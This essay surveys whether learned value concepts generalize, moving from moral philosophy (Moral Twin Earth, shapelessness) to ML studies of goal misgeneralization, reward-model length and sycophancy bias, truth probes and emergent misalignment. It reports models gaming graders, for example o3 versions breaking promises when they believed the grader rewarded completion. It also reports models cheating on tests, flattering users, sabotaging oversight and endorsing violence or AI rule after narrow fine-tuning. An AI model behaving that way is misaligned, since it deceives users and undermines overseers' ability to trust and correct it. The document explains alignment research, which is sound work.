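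Boyd admits that the theory rests on optimistic claims about human potential. A pessimist might reply that human goods often conflict. For example, a close-knit village may offer plenty of company but little privacy or freedom. If such conflicts are common and no social arrangement reduces them, "good" may be more like "jade", a single word for several kinds.

### Moral Twin Earth

Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons argued against Boyd's account of how "good" gets its reference. They adapted Hilary Putnam's thought experiment about Twin Earth, a planet where the lakes contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but isn't H₂O. When the inhabitants say "water", they refer to their own liquid. A visitor from Earth who says "that isn't water" isn't really disagreeing with them, because the visitor uses the word for a different substance.

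The moral version, which *Moral Twin Earth* (2011) summarizes, runs roughly as follows:

1. A naturalist (someone who thinks moral properties are natural ones) has to explain how moral words get their reference. Suppose that "right" refers to whatever property of actions causally regulates our practices of praise and blame.
2. Suppose that on Earth this property is maximizing happiness. "Right" then refers to maximizing happiness.
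3. On Moral Twin Earth, people also use "right" to praise actions and decide what to do, but a different property regulates their use of it, such as respecting certain duties whatever the consequences.
4. The word therefore refers to different properties on the two planets.
5. If an Earthling says that it is right to break a promise in order to make more people happy, and a Twin Earthling says that it isn't, they are talking past each other, as the visitor was about water.
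6. But they seem to be having a real disagreement about what to do. The account of reference in the first step must therefore be wrong.

In *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, Väyrynen states the objection that causal theories of reference are plausible for names and natural-kind words but not for moral words.

Some realists distrust the intuition in the last step. Jorn Sonderholm argued that it is unreliable, and Horgan and Timmons defended it in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*. Others think the story leaves out too much. Boyd's text suggests such a reply, because he says we identify the moral words of another language by their role in discussions of human goods and harms. If the Twin Earthlings have the same needs as us, the same cluster may regulate both words, and one planet may have a worse theory of it. If their word has nothing to do with anyone's well-being, it is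 less clear that we should translate it as "right". David Copp explored several further replies, but Horgan and Timmons (2000) answered in *Copping out on moral twin earth* that these only make the difficulty plainer.

Another option is to change the theory of reference. David Brink proposes that moral words refer to whatever properties people need to justify their characters, actions and institutions to one another. People on the two planets could then be talking about the same thing even though different properties currently regulate their use of moral words. *Against and For Ethical Naturalism* (2022) objects that this proposal commits Brink to anti-realism about truth, which fits badly with moral realism.

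A realist can also accept that the words refer to different properties. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) defends this response to a similar scenario from Sharon Street. Each community may be describing facts that don't depend on its opinions, and its attitudes determine only which of those facts its words pick out. This response saves realism but doesn't explain what the two communities are still arguing about.

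The problem may be smaller for narrower concepts. In *Problems for moral twin earth arguments*, Gert (2006) considers extending the argument to theories that define value by people's responses, and concludes that the extension fails for basic notions such as harm and benefit, which could then serve as building blocks for moral notions. This is encouraging for engineers, who more often train networks to avoid harm than to be good in general.

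Suppose engineers trained a separate network on each planet's writings. Even if each network learned perfectly what regulates the local use of "right", the two would give different answers wherever happiness and duty conflict. More examples from either planet would increase its network's confidence in its answer without showing which answer to act on. Moral Twin Earth therefore doesn't prevent a network from learning a community's concept from examples, but people could still reasonably ask whether a correctly learned concept should guide anyone's behavior.

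### Do the things we call cruel have anything in common?

The philosopher John McDowell argued that the things an evaluative word covers may have nothing in common that we could describe without making the evaluation. Philosophers call this the shapelessness thesis. Cruel acts, for example, include beating a dog, ignoring a child and telling someone the truth at the wrong moment. An outsider who didn't understand the concerns behind the word might see no reason to group these acts, and so might be unable to predict what else people would call cruel.

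In their reply, *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith point out that our moral judgments depend heavily on ordinary descriptions. We judge an action wrong on hearing that someone broke a promise, change our minds on learning that it saved a life, and change them back on learning that many more people died as a result. If two actions were alike in every descriptive respect, it would make no sense to call only one of them right, so the descriptions determine the verdicts. Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue that the descriptions must do this according to a pattern, because people learn moral words from a finite number of examples and go on to apply them to new cases.

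Suppose that whether an action is right depends on 20 yes-or-no facts, such as whether it breaks a promise or saves a life. These facts can combine in 2²⁰ ways, or about a million. Someone who had learned the verdicts for 10,000 combinations would have seen about 1% of them. If the verdicts followed no pattern, that person could only guess at the rest, but people do much better than guessing.

The pattern doesn't have to be simple. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism*, Aristotle already thought that moral generalizations hold only "for the most part". A fact can even count in favor of one action and against another. Pleasure usually makes an action better, but pleasure in someone's suffering makes it worse. Let p be 1 if an action gives someone pleasure and 0 if it doesn't, and let s be 1 if the pleasure is in another's suffering.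 The formula

value = p − 2ps

gives 1 for ordinary pleasure and −1 for the cruel type. A network with one middle layer can compute this easily.

Defenders of shapelessness are not convinced. Tsu, in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (2013), argues that no compelling argument refutes the thesis and that there is some good reason to believe it. A follower of McDowell can also agree that people learn a pattern but insist that the pattern is evaluative, and that a learner can pick it up only by coming to share or understand the concerns behind it. Väyrynen, in *Shapelessness in Context*, thinks that neither side has found anything special about values, and that more general factors explain why evaluative words seem to cover more than any neutral description does. Many ordinary words have the same feature. Weapons, for instance, have no common shape or chemical composition, but a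 child can still learn the word "weapon".

If Jackson, Pettit and Smith are right, a finite learner can apply moral words to new cases successfully, because people do. But a network might not learn to do so from the same examples. People also draw on things such as their own experience of pain and a tendency to sympathize. These are part of a person's inductive bias, and the pattern may be hard to find without them. In the earlier example of odd and even numbers, a rule that looked irregular in one encoding depended on a single digit in another.

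Shapelessness wouldn't prevent a network from learning the words either. Even if cruel acts share nothing that we can describe neutrally, people still call certain acts cruel, and a network could learn to predict which ones by modeling people's concerns. A language model has plenty of material for this, since people write down their reasons as well as their verdicts. But a network that predicts what people would say will reproduce their mistakes. If people don't notice a form of cruelty, the network will correctly predict that they won't call it cruel.

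### Kinds that change when people classify them

The concerns behind a value word also change, sometimes because of the word. The philosopher Ian Hacking used the term "looping" for how classifying people can change them, and how the changed people can then change the classification. When psychiatrists began to diagnose multiple personality more often, patients learned what doctors expected of the condition, and its typical symptoms changed. Classifying gold doesn't change it, and Hacking took this to be an important difference between human and natural kinds.

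Khalidi replies that such feedback also occurs outside the human world. People's ideas of a good sheepdog have guided breeding for centuries and changed the dogs, but this doesn't make the dogs any less real. On his view, a social category can be a real kind if it has its own typical causes and effects, as "refugee" does.

Brigandt adds that people's aims, including ethical and political ones, help to fix the boundaries of many human kinds. One of his examples is oppositional defiant disorder, a diagnosis for children who persistently defy adults. Different aims can favor different boundaries for the same kind. For instance, a wide definition might get help to more children, while a narrow one would avoid treating ordinary disobedience as an illness.

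American activists began using the phrase "sexual harassment" in the 1970s, and it helped people compare their experiences and bring lawsuits. A network trained only on texts from before then would have been given many descriptions of the behavior but few that called it a harm. If harm is a kind with typical effects, such as fear and people leaving their jobs, the network might use those effects to classify the behavior correctly before most writers did. But if the boundary of "harm" depends on what people later decided, the network could not have learned it from the older texts.

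On the social view, a learned value concept may be accurate for one period and later go out of date. A widely used network could speed up the change. For example, when people find out that a filter blocks a certain insult, some of them switch to a new one.

### Complex and fragile value

Writers on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people want, have had a version of this argument. In 2001 Bill Hibbard proposed training simple machines to recognize happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and building the result into more intelligent machines as their basic emotional values. In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky imagines training such a machine with smiles as positive examples and frowns, cats and a boat among the negative ones. Much later, the machine encounters a microscopic smiley face made of molecules. The training data fit both a concept of smiles that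 includes this face and one that excludes it.

So far this is Goodman's riddle again, and it would arise for gold too. Yudkowsky also claims that people exclude the molecular face because it isn't what they want, so the boundary of the concept depends on the rest of their values. He calls such a category unnatural. His other example is a patient on life support with severe brain damage. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece couldn't teach a machine whether switching off the life support would be murder. Nobody in ancient Greece faced that question, so the considerations that bear on it "cast no shadow on the training data", as Yudkowsky puts it, meaning that they had no effect on how anyone would label the pictures.

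In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky argues that leaving out one human value can make the future far less valuable. A mind with nearly all human values but no sense of boredom might spend the rest of time repeating a single excellent experience. Another might seek the feeling of having made a discovery or helped a friend without doing either. Yudkowsky thinks that some of the things that make the future valuable work more like factors in a product, where a single zero makes the whole product zero, than like terms in a sum, where losing one of ten equal terms would remove only a tenth of the total.

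He therefore predicts that a value concept learned from examples will work in familiar cases but fail badly once a powerful system can create cases unlike any in the data. Boyd's theory seems more hopeful because it says that human goods support one another. For example, people who lack variety get restless and look for some. But this correction works through human needs. A system that lacked those needs and could supply each good separately would be like the billionaire's factory, where a blueprint fixed each property of the widgets independently. The two views disagree much more about a world where AI systems control what people get than about ordinary human life.

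Language models weaken part of Yudkowsky's case. They learn from far more than labeled pictures of smiles, and they can correctly say that a molecular smiley face is not a happy person. This is some evidence that human writing contains enough information to draw many of the boundaries he worried about. The evidence doesn't extend to cases like life support in ancient Greece, where the information didn't yet exist, and it doesn't show that a system would act on the concept it uses to answer questions.

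### Are human values like trees?

John Wentworth, whose theorem about natural latents concerns what different learners must have in common, is more optimistic. In *Alignment By Default*, he imagines a simulation of every molecule in a group of people. The simulation contains all the facts about their values, but nobody could easily point to the part that represents those values. The same is true of the trees in a simulated forest. In trained networks, however, researchers often find a single unit or direction of activity that corresponds to trees. Wentworth thinks this is because "tree", like the temperature of a gas, is a natural abstraction.

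Wentworth then applies the same reasoning to human values. They are a messy product of evolution, but so are trees, and he expects people to have values in roughly the way that trees have branching patterns. He gives a 70% chance that networks trained to predict the world will represent human values in some simple way. He has since said that the essay blurred an important distinction between human values and the things people value. He is fairly confident only that the things people value are natural abstractions.

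The distinction matters for unfamiliar cases. Friendship and pain may each be concepts that any good model of human life would contain, but how much pain a friendship is worth is a further fact about people. A system that deals with people has reason to learn that fact, just as a chess player has reason to learn how the knight moves, but it would have to study people to do so.

A network that represents human values may still not pursue them. Engineers train it further on data about what people want, such as ratings, but these data are only a proxy. If raters reward answers that merely look good, "do what raters reward" fits the ratings better than "do what people want". Wentworth hopes that the data might be accurate enough to point to human values but too noisy for the network to learn how the ratings came about. Using its existing model of human values would then be the easiest way to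 score well. He isn't sure that such data exist. He puts the chance of success at 10–20% if the network represents human values simply, which he considers about 70% likely, and at about 10% overall. He thus predicts that networks will probably have the concepts they need for new cases, but that their behavior will more often follow the proxy.

Nate Soares doubts that kindness would develop in an AI system even if engineers rewarded kind behavior. *Niceness is unnatural* (2022) argues that kindness helped our ancestors form alliances, and that other traits, such as a reputation for honesty, could have served the same purpose. Human kindness also has many particular settings, such as how long patience lasts and which types of cheating provoke anger. A mind with other settings might behave in ways that we wouldn't call kind. Empathy may also depend on an accident of human design. If people use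 the same mental machinery to understand others as to understand themselves, imagining someone's pain could easily cause pain. An AI system with separate machinery might predict the pain perfectly without feeling any itself.

Finally, Soares predicts that small differences between a system's kindness and human kindness, invisible in training, will grow as the system thinks through new situations. Suppose a system is kind only when it can see a smiling person, and later notices that it treats distant people differently. A human might resolve the inconsistency by extending kindness to everyone, but the system might resolve it by dropping kindness altogether.

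Soares's argument is compatible with much of what Wentworth says, because it concerns what a system cares about, and a system can represent kindness accurately without being kind. The argument is weaker against networks that learn from human writing than against minds that develop kindness on their own, because these networks can copy the human settings from a detailed record. But the record has less detail about situations people have rarely experienced.

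### When a concept splits

Stuart Armstrong concentrates on those cases. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), an interview, he uses the term "model splintering" for what happens when the concepts behind a goal break down. His example from science is the ether, the substance that physicists once thought carried light. When they gave it up, they had to carry over results they had stated in terms of it into a new framework. Moral concepts can also splinter. A young child may use "good" for both obeying the rules and helping people, and later has to choose between them when a rule is unjust.

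Armstrong predicts that a learned value concept will often have several reasonable extensions to a new situation, and that the training examples won't favor any of them. He wants a system to notice this, work out the candidates, and then either ask people or act cautiously. For example, videos of happy people fit both the goal of making people happy and the goal of making more such videos. If H is the amount of happiness and V the number of videos, a cautious system could maximize

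log H + log V.

Suppose the system has ten units of effort to divide, and each unit produces one unit of happiness (H) or videos (V). Its best choice is five of each. Putting everything into videos would make log H minus infinity, so the system would never give up on happiness entirely. But it would still waste half its effort on videos until someone told it which goal was right.

Sometimes nobody can yet tell a network whether a value word applies to a case, because people haven't decided. *Beyond the human training distribution* gives the example of an AI that runs a company and considers making living teddy bears. Most people have never thought about whether this would be wrong. They would probably reason by analogy with servants or with experiments on human tissue, and these analogies may support different conclusions. Armstrong describes this as moving beyond our own "moral training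 data". If a system asked people about the teddy bears, they would have to come up with an answer on the spot, and how it asked could affect what they decided.

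## Do learned value concepts hold outside training conditions?

People haven't decided whether making living teddy bears would be wrong, but most agree that an assistant shouldn't praise a bad business plan to please its author. A language model could still give that praise for several reasons. It might not represent honesty at all, in which case its internal activity doesn't distinguish honest answers from dishonest ones. It might represent honesty but misapply it, for instance by counting flattery as honest. Or it might correctly represent the praise as dishonest and output it anyway, because something other than honesty governs its behavior. Detecting each failure requires different evidence, and a model that passes a test for one may fail a test for another.

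### A goal that fits the reward

Reinforcement learning trains a network by letting it act, scoring the results with a number called the reward, and making high-scoring actions more likely. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used this method to train an agent on CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In every training level, the coin was at the right-hand end, so reaching the coin and going to the end of the level earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent usually ran past it to the end, still avoiding the obstacles competently.

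Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization: an agent's skills carry over to new conditions but its goal doesn't. Under their definition, the agent must earn little reward in the new conditions, and its path must be more probable for an agent pursuing some goal than for one with no goal. The second requirement excludes an agent that merely gets stuck. The path may still fit more than one goal. The CoinRun agent might have been heading for the tall wall next to the coin, but further tests supported "go right" as its goal.

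Placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. As with the waterbirds, a few cases that separate the correlate from the target can make a large difference.

Without such cases, the result depends on the network's inductive bias, which is hard to guess. Langosco and colleagues trained one agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned to follow color rather than shape. But Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape usually mattered more in their mazes. They trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross or a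 black ring, often one goal after another. They then tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, some with colors or shapes it had never seen.

The agents' choices were surprisingly orderly. Brown and Young gave each object a score s for each agent and assumed that

P(agent chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B))).

Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the remaining pairs, although training did not require the agents to be consistent about unfamiliar objects. Agents also continued to favor features of their first goal after training on a second one. In new conditions, an agent can therefore have stable preferences that its designers never intended, and later training may not remove them.

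### When the reward depends on a learned concept

A program can check whether a player has touched a coin, but nobody knows how to write one that checks whether an answer is helpful. Engineers therefore often train a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers people would prefer, and use its scores as the reward for a language model. The reward model's learned value concept can also depend on features that only correlate with helpfulness.

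According to *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), models of this type often favor long answers even when the extra length adds nothing, and lists even where prose would be better. They may also favor sycophantic answers, which flatter users or agree with their mistakes, possibly because the people who rated the training examples favored them too. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that reward models score the same answer higher when its stated confidence is higher.

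Length is a real clue to quality because longer answers often contain more information. *Reward Bias Substitution* notes that this explains part of the link between length and reward. But training a language model to increase its reward scores is an intervention, like pushing a barometer needle. The language model can raise its score by adding words without adding information, which makes length a much weaker clue to quality.

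Correcting reward models for length is difficult. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found significant length-related biases in every reward model it tested. Engineers had trained some of these models on data curated to remove the preference for long answers, and these models could instead prefer short wrong answers to correct ones. *Reward Bias Substitution* warns that fixing one bias can redirect training toward another.

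Even an unbiased reward can spread an unwanted trait, as Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) describe in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*. They use the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Its main term is

change in the average of a trait = covariance of the trait with w,

where w is the factor by which training changes an answer's probability. Suppose half of a model's programs work, and that it describes 60% of the working ones boastfully but only 40% of the others. If training eliminates the programs that don't work, boasting rises from 50% to 60%, although the reward never depended on it.

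### Pursuing the grader's approval

Current language models have learned a good deal about how companies train them, so they could learn to aim at whatever the grader (the automated process that scores their answers) rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and one that does what its developers intend behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior.

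Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI separated the two by changing what a model believes. They fine-tuned one copy on invented documents saying that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and another copy on documents that reversed these preferences. Then they gave both copies coding tasks that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise. They did this with two versions of OpenAI's o3 model, from early and late in a training run that did not include safety training:

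| Version of o3 | Broke the promise: grader rewards completion | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke fewer promises than the early one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, so it could apply the concept of honesty well enough to keep its promise. Its written reasoning often made the choice explicit. Its behavior depended much more on what it thought would earn reward.

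The effect extended beyond honesty to tests involving arbitrary coding style choices, where later versions tended to side more with the grader against users or developers. In a different model, gpt-oss-120b, training that rewarded cheating on tests raised the average shift toward the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points.

The versions of o3 tested had no safety training, so these results don't show that the public model behaved this way. Reinforcement learning also may not generally cause reward-seeking. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), the blogger vigji reports trying the same method on Olmo 3, which has public versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and finding no similar effect.

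More varied training helped the CoinRun agent because some levels separated the coin from the end of the level. It may not help against reward-seeking, and could even make it more likely, because no training example can separate the grader's approval from the reward. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and co-authors present a mathematical framework for how traits spread during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favors strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model.

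Suppose a model can solve each type of task through either a habit specific to that task or by working out what the grader wants. The habit is initially 1,000 times as likely. Each round of training doubles the weight of every strategy that earned reward, and there is enough computing for 20 rounds:

| Types of task | Rounds per type | Growth of each habit | Growth of reward-seeking | Odds of habit to reward-seeking |
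|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 2²⁰ | 2²⁰ | 1,000 to 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 2¹⁰ | 2²⁰ | About even |
| 20 | 1 | 2 | 2²⁰ | About 1 to 500 |

But the same calculation also favors a model that tries to do what users want, if the grader usually rewards this. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motivations that do as well as possible in training, and considers it far from certain that any of them will arise. Which motivation training produces depends partly on how often it comes up at the start and partly on the grader's mistakes. When the grader rewards flattery, for example, a reward-seeking model that has learned this has an advantage over one that tries to be honest.

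### Does a direction for truth transfer?

Researchers can also look for a value concept inside a model. In 2023 Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported that linear probes could separate true statements from false ones in a language model's activity, and that a probe fitted to one subject often worked on others. *How High Is 0.6?* compared their probes with classifiers that used only the wording of the statements:

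| Fitted to | Tested on | Wording only | Probe, 13-billion-weight model | Probe, 70-billion-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish–English translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| "Larger than" only | "Smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

The first row is good evidence for a general representation of truth, because comparisons of numbers share almost no wording with translations. In the second row, the smaller model's probe was wrong nearly every time. A probe fitted only to statements like "61 is larger than 52" can succeed by detecting whether the first number is bigger, which gives the wrong answer for every "smaller than" statement. Fitting the probe to both types of statement rules out this shortcut.

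Negation causes a similar reversal. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) fitted probes to simple factual statements. Probes from an early layer classified similar statements almost perfectly, but they classified true negated statements as false and false ones as true. This may be because the early layers encode whether two things go together, such as Paris and France, which matches truth in "Paris is in France" but not in "Paris is not in France". Probes from the middle layers worked on both simple and negated statements.

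*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes transferred well between most domains but failed on sycophantic lying, which is lying to please someone. A single probe fitted to all the domains together did well on them, so the models had a general direction for truth. They also had narrower directions, and altering these changed the models' behavior more effectively than altering the general one. The later training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant moved sycophantic lying further from other types of falsehood, which may help explain why assistants flatter their users.

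Probes for truth are still too fragile to rely on. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) reviews studies in which probes transferred weakly to new data or were sensitive to paraphrases and typos. Fitting one probe to several datasets often helps, much as retraining the last layer on balanced images helped the Waterbirds networks.

### From insecure code to malice

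Value concepts can also generalize much further than engineers intend. In 2025 Jan Betley and other researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests, with answers that contained security flaws the user wasn't told about. The examples contained no other bad behavior. Yet when asked about unrelated subjects, the model sometimes praised violence or said that AI should rule over people, which the researchers called emergent misalignment. On eight selected questions it gave such answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o almost never did.

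Their controls suggest that the flawed code alone wasn't responsible. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had requested it for a computer security class, which made it a reasonable answer.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* and extended it to bad advice in eight areas, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. For each area, they used GPT-4o to write 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Training on either type of wrong answer made the model broadly harmful, with a slightly stronger effect from the subtle ones, while training on correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, one model trained only on bad car advice suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme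 and counterfeiting.

Wang and colleagues also tested two explanations for the misalignment. The first was that fine-tuning had only undone the model's safety training, but a version of GPT-4o without that training became about as misaligned. The second was that the bad answers contained hints of malice, because a language model had been told to write them incorrectly. To test this, they used reinforcement learning to train the reasoning model o3-mini, which wrote its own answers and received only a score, with higher scores for wrong answers. It also became broadly misaligned. Wang and colleagues infer that general misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it.

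The effect varies a good deal. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained six smaller models on bad advice mixed with an equal amount of ordinary conversation, and only one became significantly misaligned, at a rate of 18%. Wang and colleagues found no broad misalignment after training a model to cheat on real coding tasks, though the model became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight.

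Recovery is also harder to interpret than it first appeared. Wang and colleagues removed the misalignment caused by insecure code with about 200 harmless examples. But Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found that a superficial feature, the length of the answers, could produce an apparently rapid recovery. They trained a model on bad financial advice, then good advice, then bad again. A few dozen good examples seemed to remove the misalignment and even protect the model against the second round of bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and bad advice could misalign the model again. Their experiments did reproduce the original misalignment, so the results cast more doubt on how easily training reverses it than on whether it exists.

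### Why narrow training spreads

Wang and colleagues separated GPT-4o's activity into about 2.1 million features. They looked for features that became more active after fine-tuning on bad advice and tested whether changing them affected the model's behavior. Ten had especially strong effects. Increasing the activity of one, which they called the "toxic persona," made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and reducing it made the misaligned models behave better. This feature was active in every misaligned model they examined, including those trained on different subjects.

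This explains how training on bad car advice could affect advice about money, since both depend partly on one feature. It doesn't explain why training changes that feature when it could teach the model to give bad advice only about cars. Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and other researchers found that this narrow solution exists, but that models learned it only when an extra penalty discouraged changes in their answers on other subjects. The general solution fit the training examples better for the same size of change to the model, and it was less sensitive to random disturbances. So the network's inductive bias favors the general solution, even though the training examples also permit the narrow one.

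Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the learning schedule to look for a narrow solution, but no run produced a model that fit the bad examples as well and clearly behaved better elsewhere. They also found that a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning helped predict how badly it would answer that question afterwards. The pattern of misbehavior therefore depends partly on what the model had already learned.

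How far training spreads may also be predictable. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, compared how often models showed a trained behavior on the training subject and elsewhere. Let z(p) be the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area below it, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) ≈ 1. Approximately,

z(rate elsewhere) = a + b × z(rate on the training subject),

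with similar values of a and b for different families and sizes of model. If a is −1 and b is 1, for example, a model that behaves badly in 50% of its answers on the training subject does so in 16% elsewhere, and 84% goes with 50%. Training for less time moves a model down this line, so it misbehaves less elsewhere mainly because it has learned less. For unsafe behavior, however, changing only the later layers made the line flatter. With b = 0.5, 84% would go with only 31%. Engineers can therefore partly separate the narrow lesson from the broad one, but ordinary training doesn't do this for them.

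A behavior also spreads further if the model learns it while acting much as it usually does. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) trained a model to cheat for reward while playing a role such as "Competitor". When the researchers first trained the role to resemble the model's usual character, the cheating was no longer confined to that role, and their measure of confinement fell from 34.6 points to 2.0.

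### Bad acts or bad writers?

Emergent misalignment might show that language models have a single concept of badness that covers insecure code, dangerous medical advice and tyranny. That would be encouraging in one respect, because the models would have found something that very different wrongs have in common, as Boyd's theory of goodness might lead us to hope. But the models may instead have learned which types of writer produce which types of text.

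Another experiment suggests the second explanation. In December 2025, Betley and other researchers reported that fine-tuning models on outdated bird names led them to answer other questions as if it were the nineteenth century. Old bird names aren't bad, so a concept of badness can't explain this. The names appear alongside old spellings, technology and opinions because the same people used them all in their writing. Similarly, someone who hides flaws in another person's code may be more likely to recommend robbing a bank.

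A calculation shows how this could work. Suppose a model starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 that it is writing as someone conscientious and not as someone malicious, and that a malicious writer is ten times as likely to produce code with a hidden flaw. After three such examples the odds are even, and after six they are 1,000 to 1 in favor of malice. If the user asked for the flaw for a security class, both writers would supply it, so the odds don't change. Ordinary conversations would shift the odds back, which may be why mixing them in usually prevented the effect. (Training doesn't literally calculate these odds, but it favors changes that make the examples more probable.)

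Some of the misaligned reasoning models referred to a character, such as a "bad boy persona" or "AntiGPT", in their written reasoning. They did so more often than models trained on good advice. The feature Wang and colleagues found also seems to represent a type of character more than a single trait.

The two explanations are compatible, since a model might represent a malicious character partly by representing malice. But the evidence doesn't suggest that one concept controls all of the bad behavior. In the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B, fine-tuning on risky financial advice lowered the model's score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%. The researchers then pushed its activity in a direction that had represented honesty before the fine-tuning. Two ways of doing this raised the honesty score to 79.4% and 74.6%, but the model still gave misaligned answers 24.2% and 20.8% of the time. So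 the model still represented honesty in much the same way after becoming less honest, and making it honest removed only about half of its other bad behavior.

Types of writer can be real kinds in Boyd's sense, because a person's character and period keep many of their habits together. But an act is harmful because of its effects on people, regardless of who would recommend it. A model that represented harm as what malicious writers would recommend would recognize most malicious acts, but it might miss harm that decent people recommended. For example, well-meaning doctors prescribed bloodletting for centuries, and their writings wouldn't sound malicious.

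People also find side effects like these hard to foresee. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) asked machine-learning researchers to read training data and predict which behavior it would cause. The researchers were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and a leading language model was right 86% of the time. Ye and colleagues had built most of this data to be surprising, but surprising side effects also occur in practice. They mention a dataset of business skills used to train Claude Opus 4.7 that turned out to make the model less honest.

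### Good values that spread

If bad behavior can spread from one subject to many, good behavior might too. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They generated realistic conversations that called for one of 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness or openness to correction, in 12 areas of life. In one conversation, a user writing about a treatment for Crohn's disease asked whether a study the model had cited earlier was real, and a good answer had to withdraw the claim plainly. They replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning with these conversations and compared it with a model that had the same amount of ordinary training.

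The model trained on the new conversations did better on 44 of 53 tests of safety, honesty and related qualities that the researchers had not used in training. Its average score was 9.1 percentage points higher. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, as were declines on three tests.

A second experiment trained a model using conversations about health only. The model did better on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, by 11.3 points on average. For example, when coding problems had no honest solution, it scored 0.400 for not cheating, compared with 0.136 for the ordinary model. Training that left out health and science also improved answers about health. Another control used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness. It produced no significant improvement on any of ten tests, so the conversation topics can't explain the gains.

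The good behavior also held up better under pressure. The researchers added instructions that pushed the models toward giving either harmful or careful medical answers, and averaged the scores on five health tests:

| | Ordinary instructions | Harmful instructions | Careful instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.395 | 0.144 | 0.483 |
| With beneficial traits | 0.455 | 0.336 | 0.548 |

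Both models improved by a similar amount under the careful instructions, so the new training hadn't simply made the model ignore instructions.

It also seemed to limit emergent misalignment. After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, the model with beneficial traits got worse at medicine, but its score on a general test of misalignment fell by only 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a model without the reinforcement learning. The comparison doesn't show whether the beneficial traits made the difference, because a large amount of any reinforcement learning might have had a similar effect.

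These experiments answer part of Yudkowsky's worry about value concepts learned from examples. The model trained on health learned to behave well in other areas too, and its training affected what it did as well as what it could recognize. But the new conditions were mostly ones that people understand well enough to write tests for.

The results are weaker evidence that the models learned a single concept of goodness. If one concept governed their behavior, a model that did well on one test should usually do well on others. Across a range of OpenAI's models, the average rank correlation between such tests was only about 0.11, and a single underlying factor explained 28% of the variation. Both figures are higher than chance would produce, so the tests have something in common, but much of what they measure is separate.

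Reward-seeking is another possible explanation. A model that had learned what graders look for in questions about honesty and safety would also do better on tests of both. The reduction in cheating on code is some evidence against this, because a model that sought only to pass the automatic checks would have cheated. But a reward-seeking model might also not cheat if it recognized the problem as a test of its honesty. The method that Højmark and colleagues used on o3 could help show whether the beneficial behavior persists when the model believes that graders reward something else.

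Outside researchers have partly reproduced the results. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, built their own conversations because OpenAI had not released its training data. With GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller open model, they found the same improvement in untrained areas, on other alignment tests, and when the model was given harmful instructions. They found much weaker effects in other models, and suspect that their conversations weren't good enough to teach those models much and that the newer models had little room to improve because they already behaved well.
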